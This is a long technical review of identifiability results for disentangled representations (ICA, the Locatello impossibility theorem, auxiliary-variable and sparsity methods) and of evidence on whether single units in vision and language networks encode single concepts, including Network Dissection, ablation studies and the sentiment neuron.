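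PCA can't detect this because u and v are uncorrelated. Comon (1994), in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?*, presented ICA as an extension of PCA that minimizes all statistical dependence, not just correlation. According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, Comon's uniqueness proof used the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, any variable that contributes to both must be Gaussian. So when at most one latent is Gaussian, a linear unmixing with independent outputs must return the original latents, up to order and scale. If several latents are Gaussian, ICA can still separate the others, but the Gaussian ones stay mixed together.

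Comon's result requires at least as many observed variables as latents. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives the exact condition for recovering the mixing when latents outnumber observed variables, as with an overcomplete dictionary.

### Non-linear mixtures

The guarantee no longer holds if the mixing can be any non-linear function. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; journal version 1999) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions in that case. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as an independent component, because for any two observed variables, some function of both is independent of the first.

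Height and weight, for example, are related. But a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, because at every height it is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Height and this percentile are therefore two independent components that together determine both height and weight. Weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight are another such pair. Which pair, if either, consists of the true factors can't be determined from the data alone.

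Assuming a non-Gaussian distribution no longer helps, because a non-linear function can give each component any continuous distribution, however sharply peaked. Restricting the mixing function helps a little. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that with two components and a mixing function that preserves angles, the solution is unique up to a rotation.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), which appeared at a conference in 2019. Their theorem assumes that z consists of two or more independent latents whose joint distribution has a density. Infinitely many one-to-one functions f then give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though at almost every point a small change in any one latent changes every coordinate of f(z).

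The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each latent by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile.
3. Rotate these Gaussians so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distribution.

Only the rotation mixes the latents, and it leaves the distribution of the Gaussians unchanged. With two latents that are uniform between 0 and 1 and the 45-degree rotation from the first example, the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, but (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.18). Changing only the first latent, from 0.5 to 0.9, changes both new latents by the same amount.

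A second generative model can use f(z) as its latents, undo f in its decoder and produce the same images. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is then entangled with respect to f(z). *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even unlimited data could not distinguish the two models. This doesn't contradict Comon's result, because f is generally non-linear when the latents are not Gaussian, and a linear decoder can't undo it.

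The theorem does not cover latents that are exactly zero with some probability, because they have no density. This does not prove that such latents are recoverable. The theorem also allows any generative model, whereas real data may have structure that favours one solution. Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovery requires a method with a built-in preference for certain solutions (an inductive bias) and data for which that preference is correct.

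### Twelve thousand models

To test whether existing methods had the right inductive biases, Locatello and colleagues trained six variants of the VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. They used seven data sets: dSprites, three versions of it with random colours, noise or backgrounds from Munch's *The Scream*, and one set each of images of cars, toys and simple 3D scenes. For each method and data set, they tried six penalty strengths with 50 random starts each, which produced more than 12,000 models. All had the same architecture and ten latents. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement.

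On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Adding penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random start. No method was consistently best, and a good run with a bad setting often beat a bad run with a good one. Locatello and colleagues fixed the settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with different ones.

As intended, the penalties made latent values sampled from the encoder less correlated. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and the correlations between its dimensions generally increased with penalty strength. The exception was a method that penalized those correlations directly.

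A researcher without labels would also need a way to identify good models. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and estimated total correlation did not reliably predict disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues then tested whether good settings transfer. They chose the setting that scored highest for one random start, applied it to another, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

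| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A random choice would win about half the time. For unlabelled data, only the right-hand column is relevant, and there the advantage is small.

Finally, they tested the common claim that disentangled representations let models learn later tasks from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is only weak evidence against the claim, since the methods had not reliably produced disentangled models. They did not test whether people find disentangled representations easier to interpret.

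### Labels, pairs and video

Later work made recovery possible by adding information that makes a rotation detectable. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that each observation comes with another variable, such as a class label or the time segment it belongs to, and that the latents are independent once this variable is known. Suppose z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ has variance 1 in one segment, and the reverse in another. The rotated latents u and v then have a covariance of −1.5 in the first segment and 1.5 in the second. These cancel out over the whole data set, so detecting the dependence requires knowing the segments.

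Their theorem recovers the latents up to order and a separate transformation of each one, even if the decoder is non-linear. It requires a one-to-one decoder and enough variety among the segments. For five latents whose means and variances both change, it needs at least eleven segments. If only the means of the Gaussians change, u and v remain independent within every segment and the rotation again cannot be detected.

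In a simulation with five latents and 40 segments, the recovered latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. A VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE, none of which used the segment labels, failed to recover the true latents. The published paper claimed that the theorem covers discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew this claim after finding an error in the proof.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors, without labelling which ones. If two images differ only in the object's size, z₂ changes and z₁ does not, whereas u and v both change. The theorem assumes that every pair differs in the same known number of factors. For any factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two random pairs. Nelson and colleagues later required much the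 same of the atoms in a sparse autoencoder.

For each pair, the practical method estimates which latents have changed and averages the encoder's output for the rest, so it doesn't need to know how many factors differ. Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five data sets and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The method gave clearly better disentanglement, and reconstruction error was enough to select good models without labels. It worked best when few factors changed at once. However, the researchers had made the pairs by changing known factors.

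In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) found a natural source of pairs in video. They measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between frames; most were small and a few were large. Their model therefore keeps Gaussian latents but assumes that changes between frames are sparse.

If z₁ changes by 1 and z₂ stays the same, the absolute changes add up to 1. For u and v they add up to 1.41, so the rotation makes the change less sparse. The squared changes add up to 1 in both cases, so a Gaussian model of the changes would not detect the rotation. If the changes are sparse, the theorem shows that the latents can be recovered up to order and sign, even after non-linear mixing.

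The proof assumes that different factors change independently and that the model has the correct distribution for those changes. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that real video violates the first assumption, because motion typically changes both an object's position and its apparent size.

### Non-negative activity

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) assume that a neuron's activity can't be negative and that activity uses energy, instead of adding labels or pairs.

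Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are each uniform between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents e₁ must add a constant of 1 to stay non-negative. A neuron that represents 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has the same variance, but this combination can fall to −1.4, so the neuron must add 1.4. The average squared activity is 1.33 for the first neuron and 2.29 for the second. Minimizing activity at a fixed total variance therefore gives each neuron at most one factor.

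A further theorem extends this to data that mix the factors linearly along perpendicular directions. The published theorem is false as written because it omits some necessary assumptions, which the current version of the paper adds. The proofs cover only representations that are linear in the factors, but non-linear networks also separated factors in simulations. On a standard set of 3D scenes, VAEs with these constraints generally had a higher MIG than β-VAEs.

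Sparsity constraints did not separate the factors in these simulations, in which the factors were uniform. A calculation for the 45-degree turn suggests why. The table gives the average L1 penalty on the two latents.

| Distribution of each latent | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero 90% of the time, otherwise uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Always uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
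| Standard Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The L1 penalty is lowest on the correct axes when the latents are sparse, lowest on the wrong axes when they are uniform, and the same on all axes when they are Gaussian. Minimizing it is therefore a good way to find the factors only if they are sparse.

### Does this carry over to a trained network?

Barlow first valued sparse codes for their economy. In the linear case, the purpose of sparsity is instead to single out one set of axes among many that reconstruct the data equally well. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders, where the sparsity penalty adds a further hypothesis to the hypothesis that features are linear.

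The linear hypothesis is surprising, because factors combine non-linearly in images and text. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) suggest that a network undoes the non-linear mixing as it learns its task. They rely on a 2024 proof by Reizinger and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify objects recovers the true latents up to a linear transformation. Sparse coding would then only have to undo the remaining linear mixing.

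As an illustration, Klindt and colleagues added an image model's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activation for a picture of both. Ten further examples supported the result. Adding pixel values instead did not work.

The theorem does not quite fit the networks that sparse autoencoders are meant to explain. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes as many neurons as latents, which rules out superposition. It also assumes dense latents on the surface of a sphere, whereas sparse coding needs latents that are mostly zero. It applies only to a network that has reached the best possible training loss, and only to the layer that feeds the final classifier, so it provides no guarantee for the middle layers of a language model.

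Since nobody has a list of a network's true features, Klindt and colleagues propose judging a learned dictionary by its interpretability. They assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of several. "Elephant" does seem easier to interpret than "elephant or ball", but a network might also use features that have no simple description.

The independence assumption is even harder to defend, because features in a hierarchy, such as "base64" and its special cases, are not independent. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that all features are independent and equally likely to be active. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one training algorithm recovers the features even when they outnumber the dimensions, but again only for data from a specified statistical model.

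*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that Chanin and colleagues found a latent in a large language model's autoencoder can seem to stand for one concept yet stay inactive on inputs that plainly contain that concept, because more specific latents have absorbed its activation. The sparsity objective causes this when features form a hierarchy, and changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity does not prevent it.

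## Do single units in vision networks stand for single concepts?

The best-known candidates for Barlow's cardinal cells come from the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a second session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing that had produced a response.

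One unit in a patient's hippocampus, a region involved in memory, fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Her written name looks nothing like her face, so this unit seemed to represent her identity.

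Such units were a minority. Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same subject. Eight of the 51 responded to two subjects. About two thirds of the 993 units were signals that may combine several neurons.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that the first unit represents only Jennifer Aniston. They had tested a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, yet easily found ones that neurons responded to, and they took this as a sign that each neuron responds to several subjects. Suppose a patient can recognize 10,000 people and things, and each neuron stands for exactly one. A set of 94 pictures would then include the right subject for fewer than one neuron in a hundred, but more than one unit in eight responded. The comparison is rough, because interviews with the patients had guided the choice of pictures.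 The recordings are therefore good evidence for a sparse code that represents identity, but not for one concept per neuron. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that these neurons tend to leave out sensory detail, which the neocortex supplies.

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit's response to as many images as they like. The search that found the 2012 cat unit did this, but only for a few concepts chosen in advance.

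### Are units more meaningful than random directions?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether single units deserve special attention. They collected the images that most strongly activated a unit, then did the same for a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the units in the layer. They tried this on a network for handwritten digits and on AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. They concluded that the whole space of activations carries the meaning, not the individual units.

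Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, without a numerical score. Looking only at the most strongly activating images can also make a direction that responds to several concepts seem to respond to just one. Suppose one unit detects dogs and another detects cars, and each reaches 10 on a clear picture of its object. A direction that adds 0.8 of the first to 0.6 of the second reaches 8 for dogs and 6 for cars. If dogs and cars rarely appear together, its top ten images will all show dogs, even though it also responds strongly to cars. They acknowledged that their analysis did not explain behaviour on the rest of the images.

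A year later, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported many units with clear meanings. They compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to sort pictures into 1,000 kinds of object and the other into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or street. The scene network is the more interesting case because it was trained without object labels.

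These are convolutional networks, which apply each unit at every position in the image, so a unit produces a map of activations instead of a single number. For each unit, online workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the regions that activated it. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the images fitted the theme.

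Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Units for the same object often responded to different versions of it, such as different types of lamp. There were 115 units that detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggested that these might represent textures or parts, or that learning was incomplete.

The objects with the most units were usually those that best distinguished scenes. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most informative one for recognizing a scene (0.84) than with how often it appeared in the images (0.54). In a separate test, the researchers removed objects from a picture one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least, until the network no longer recognized the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms.

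This study also relied on each unit's top images, and it did not test random directions the same way. The two results therefore did not settle whether units are special.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a score that can be calculated for any unit or direction. They combined several collections of labelled images into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels outline the exact region where the concept appears. The method has five steps:

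1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare this region, M, with the labelled region L for each concept.
5. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept, provided that the match is above a cutoff.

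The score for a match is the intersection over union, summed over the images:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose the images contain 100,000 positions, so the unit's region covers 500. Lamps cover 1,000 positions, and 300 of the unit's 500 lie on lamps. The two regions together cover 500 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,200 positions, so the score is 300/1,200 = 0.25. A score of 0.25 is close to the best results in practice. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, singles out detectors for buses and airplanes that scored above 0.25.

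However, the cutoff is only 0.04. In this example, 58 positions on lamps would be enough (58/1,442 is just above 0.04), so the unit would count as a lamp detector even if 88% of its strongest activity lay elsewhere. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The score is therefore suitable for comparing networks, but it does not show that a typical detector is selective.

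The score also cannot show that a unit responds to only one concept. If half of the unit's 500 positions lay on cats and half on cars, and cats and cars each covered 1,000 positions, the unit would score 0.2 for both. The method would keep one of the two labels and count the unit as a good detector.

### Which layers and networks have the most detectors?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by asking people whether each one described the image regions that most strongly activated the unit. They used an AlexNet trained on scenes and tested only the units whose descriptions people had already agreed on. The table combines their results with the breakdown by type in the extended study.

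| Convolutional layer | Units with an agreed description | Colour or texture units | Object units | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects dominate the last layer. Even in the last layer, people rejected 29% of the automatic labels. These percentages exclude the 62 units without an agreed description.

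Bau and colleagues compared whole layers by their number of unique detectors, which is how many different concepts match at least one unit. Newer and deeper networks generally had more. In the extended study, ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour.

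The number of unique detectors also depended on layer size. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more of them and left accuracy almost unchanged, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network could not separate more concepts, or that more would not have helped with its task. A third possibility is that Broden had no labels for the additional concepts, since a unit that detects something missing from Broden gets a low score.

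### What happens when the axes rotate

Bau and colleagues used the same score to retest the claim about random directions. They randomly rotated the space defined by the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of all 256 units. The rotation loses no information, so a network that first reversed it would give exactly the same answers.

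The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations removed fewer of them. The extended study repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. It also retrained the later layers from scratch, and they reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones. The units were much easier to label than random directions, although the rest of the network could use either about equally well.

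This result contradicts the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues, and the extended study offers an explanation. As with the mixture of dogs and cars, the top images for a random combination looked highly consistent for some concepts, such as heads, but the combination scored lower than the best unit over the whole data set.

The rotation test compares units only with random directions. If a network represents concepts along directions that each mix a few units, a random mixture of 256 units would still be harder to interpret than a single unit. So the test shows that the axes are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are the most interpretable directions.

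The alignment also depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales each unit's activations, slightly raised the accuracy of an AlexNet but considerably reduced its number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the technique lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

### Does the network need its selective units?

A unit may match a concept without affecting the network's answer. One way to find out is ablation, which sets the unit's output to zero and measures how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether selective units matter more than others. They measured selectivity for the classes that the network had learned to recognize:

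selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by ablating it was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. The later layers showed no relationship. Results were similar in a larger network trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

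They also found that networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that performed best on new images were more robust to ablation than the five that performed worst. Batch normalization made networks more robust and their units less selective, consistent with its effect on the number of detectors.

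This result doesn't settle the question of concept detectors, for two reasons. Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for whole classes, and they note that units selective for features might behave differently. They also measured how much removing units lowered overall performance. If a unit matters for only one of 1,000 equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network can no longer recognize that class.

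*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) took up the question of what predicts a unit's contribution. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, then measured the damage separately for each class. Their network, a VGG-16, sorts images into 365 kinds of scene and has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They ranked the units by their importance for each class on the training images and tested the effect on new ones, which avoids the circular selection behind the 2012 cat unit. For "ski resort", the results were:

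| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts against all other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. In other classes too, removing the 20 most important units reduced accuracy for the class, to 53.0% on average. Units important to many classes tended to match concepts better. The network represents a scene by a combination of objects, and some of those objects have units of their own. This is similar to the semi-local code for coloured shapes.

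The labels also helped to explain an error. Bau and colleagues changed a picture of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, but the network classified it as a bedroom. The change had made the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees less active, and the units for beds, heads and sofas more active.

Some of the best units were still imprecise. The network had a unit for airplanes, although its training included no airplane label. The unit's overlap with airplanes was 9.0%. If its active region and the airplanes covered equal areas, only about a sixth of each would lie inside the other. The unit was better at detecting whether an image contained an airplane, with an accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet pictures, where chance is 50%. Some of the poor overlap comes from the measurement, since the unit's map has only 14 by 14 positions. This study also used a segmentation network to outline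 the concepts, and that network's own average overlap with human labels for objects was 23.4%.

### Editing images through their units

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) extended the method to image generators. A generator's units are active before the image exists, so a unit that is active where a lamp will appear may help to draw the lamp, but it is not detecting it. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes the two phases of the extended method. Dissection finds units whose activity matches a type of object in the finished image. Intervention switches those units off and on, and compares how much of the object appears in the two images.

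The 2020 study reports the effects of switching units off and on in a generator trained on pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited it, but almost never added one to a tree or the sky.

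These edits are stronger evidence than a match between activity and labels, because they show that the units affect what appears in the image. They also show that the units do not fully control it. Removing the 20 units left nearly half of the tree pixels, and later layers determined whether a door could appear. In a network that generated images of kitchens, one unit predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy, but some images had large windows even though the unit was inactive.

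The generator's training included no labels for objects or scenes. These units acquired clear effects without the extra training term that InfoGAN had needed to do the same for a few of its input codes. Researchers still had to search for these units with a set of known concepts.

### Concepts spread over many units

If a concept involves several units, combining them should detect it better than using one. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned one weight per unit for each concept in Broden, so that the weighted sum of the units' activation maps outlined the concept as well as possible. They found that most concepts needed several units and that many units contributed to several concepts. They also tried limiting each concept to a few units. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) reports that Fong and Vedaldi recommended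 16 units for objects.

A concept vector with 16 non-zero weights is sparse in the sense that the concept involves few units. In a sparse autoencoder, sparsity instead means that few concepts are active for each input, and each atom may involve every unit in the layer.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim and colleagues let a concept correspond to any direction in a network's activation space, rather than only a single unit. A researcher collects examples of a concept and a set of random images, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector is the direction in which the classifier's score for the concept rises fastest. The researcher then tests whether a small move in this direction would raise the network's score for a class. If it would for 80 of 100 images of the class, the concept's score is 0.8. *Trustworthy Machine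 Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters when a network classifies people as doctors.

This method can test concepts that nobody considered when training the network, and it needs only examples, not outlines. But finding such a direction does not prove that the network has a feature for the concept, as with "red" in the local code. Testing the direction's effect on the network's answer helps, although the direction may reflect something else the examples share, such as their background. Kim and colleagues leave finding concepts automatically to future work, and dictionary learning attempts to do this.

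### Cats, cars and spiders

Some units respond to seemingly unrelated things. In the extended version of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues showed one GoogLeNet unit that responded to horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. They described these as generalizations, which is plausible because horses and dogs both have four legs and a jet's body is roughly a white ellipsoid.

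That explanation is less convincing for the neuron in Inception v1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generated images that strongly activated it and found cat eyes and whiskers in some and shiny car fronts in others, rather than a shape common to both. They also traced how one such mixture arises. An earlier layer has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. In an early use of the idea of superposition, they suggested that this saves neurons and causes little confusion, because dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place.

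*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) examines CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. One of its neurons responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, much like the unit that responded to Halle Berry's face and name. Another responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

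Whether the spider neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as one concept. An observer could label it "things associated with spiders" and call it monosemantic, or count animals, words and fictional characters separately and say it responds to three concepts. The cat and car neuron is more clearly polysemantic because no reasonable label covers both, but many units fall between the two.

### Measuring selectivity without a list of concepts

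One way to avoid a fixed list of concepts is to test whether people can predict a unit's behaviour. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then asked them which of two new images would activate it more. None of the nine networks tested had units easier to predict than GoogLeNet's, although some were much larger and newer. Network Dissection had ranked GoogLeNet near the bottom, but it counted the Broden concepts a layer covers, whereas this experiment measured how well people understand a typical unit.

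Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, automated the comparison of images. They scored each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, as measured by a separate image network, and gave more weight to images that activate it strongly. The latents of sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP generally scored higher than CLIP's own neurons. This supports the view that better directions than the neuron axes exist, at least by this measure. But the score depends on how the image network measures similarity, so a unit that responds to both a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider" could score low.

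## Do single neurons in language networks stand for single concepts?

To study what a unit in a language network responds to, a researcher can colour each character of a text by the unit's value. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, using networks that read one character at a time and predict the next. They trained some on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux operating system.

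These networks are recurrent, which means that they carry numbers over from one character to the next. In the type that Karpathy and colleagues mostly studied, long short-term memory (LSTM), each unit has a memory cell c with the update

c ← f·c + i·g

Here g is a new value between −1 and 1. The gates f and i, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value stays and how much of the new one enters. When i is 0, the cell keeps its value indefinitely if f is 1, but if f is 0.99, the value falls to 45% of its starting level over an 80-character line.

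Karpathy and colleagues found one cell that started each line at a high value and decayed until the line break, so its value tracked the length of the line so far. Another was on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Networks trained on code had cells that tracked comments and indentation depth. The quotation cell could stay on for about 230 characters, although training had sent error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalize to longer ones.

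The evidence for these cells is a handful of coloured passages. A separate comparison showed that the networks use distant context, because they predicted special characters that depend on it better than a model based on counts of short character sequences. But that result is about the networks as a whole, not the quotation cell.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a unit for a more abstract concept, sentiment. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units for a month to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a linear classifier on the units' values at the end of each text to tell positive texts from negative ones. An L1 penalty on the classifier's weights favoured solutions that used few units, and one unit stood out as a predictor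 of sentiment.

A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified the sentiment of 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit's value contains almost all the information the network retains about sentiment.

Fixing the unit at 1 made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced negative ones. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

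It is still unclear why sentiment ended up in one unit. Radford and colleagues point out that sentiment helps predict the rest of a review, and that an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may encourage features to align with individual units. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, adds that the network did less well on long documents and on text unlike reviews.

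Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether sentiment depends on the sentiment neuron alone. They trained new classifiers on the original network's units, using all of them, all except that neuron, and that neuron only.

| Data set | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford film review sentences | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.5% |
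| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 87.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.4% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 92.3% | 91.8% | 91.5% |

Removing the neuron made almost no difference. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using a random set of 100 units, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron. The claim that one neuron holds almost all the sentiment information fits best for the IMDB reviews, which Radford and colleagues had based it on.

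However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's input and left it in the language network. The units of a recurrent network influence each other at every step, so some of the information in the other units may have come from the sentiment neuron. Their result shows that sentiment can also be read from other units. It doesn't contradict the experiment in which fixing the neuron's value changed the generated reviews. It is still striking that one unit predicts sentiment almost as well as a hundred random ones.

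They found another problem with the label. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford sentence cut the all-unit classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 52.2%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text was robust to the change. The values at the end of a text therefore seem to reflect the sentiment of the most recent words more than that of the whole text.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* later reported that, across a range of models, a single direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment. A network may therefore represent sentiment in a simple way even if it has no sentiment neuron.

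### Ranking neurons with probes

The sentiment neuron was found because a classifier gave it a large weight. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general method. They recorded the activations of translation networks and language models for each word of a text, then trained a linear probe to predict a property of the word, such as its part of speech, from those activations. They ranked neurons for that property by the size of their weights in the probe.

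Their training cost includes a penalty on the probe's weights θ:

λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

If two neurons carry the same information, the L1 penalty in the first term may keep one and discard the other, so the ranking would miss a relevant neuron. The second term penalises squared weights, which favours sharing the weight between the two neurons.

To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked 10% of neurons. They either set the other neurons to zero and left the probe unchanged, or trained a new probe on only the neurons they kept. The table shows the accuracy for English parts of speech in a translation network.

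| Neurons kept | Same probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Highest-ranked 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Lowest-ranked 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The middle column confirms that the ranking reflects which neurons the probe used. But a new probe could recover most of the information from the neurons at the bottom of the ranking, so the property is spread across many neurons. These accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because a probe could score well just by recognizing words. Always choosing a word's most common part of speech gives 91.6%.

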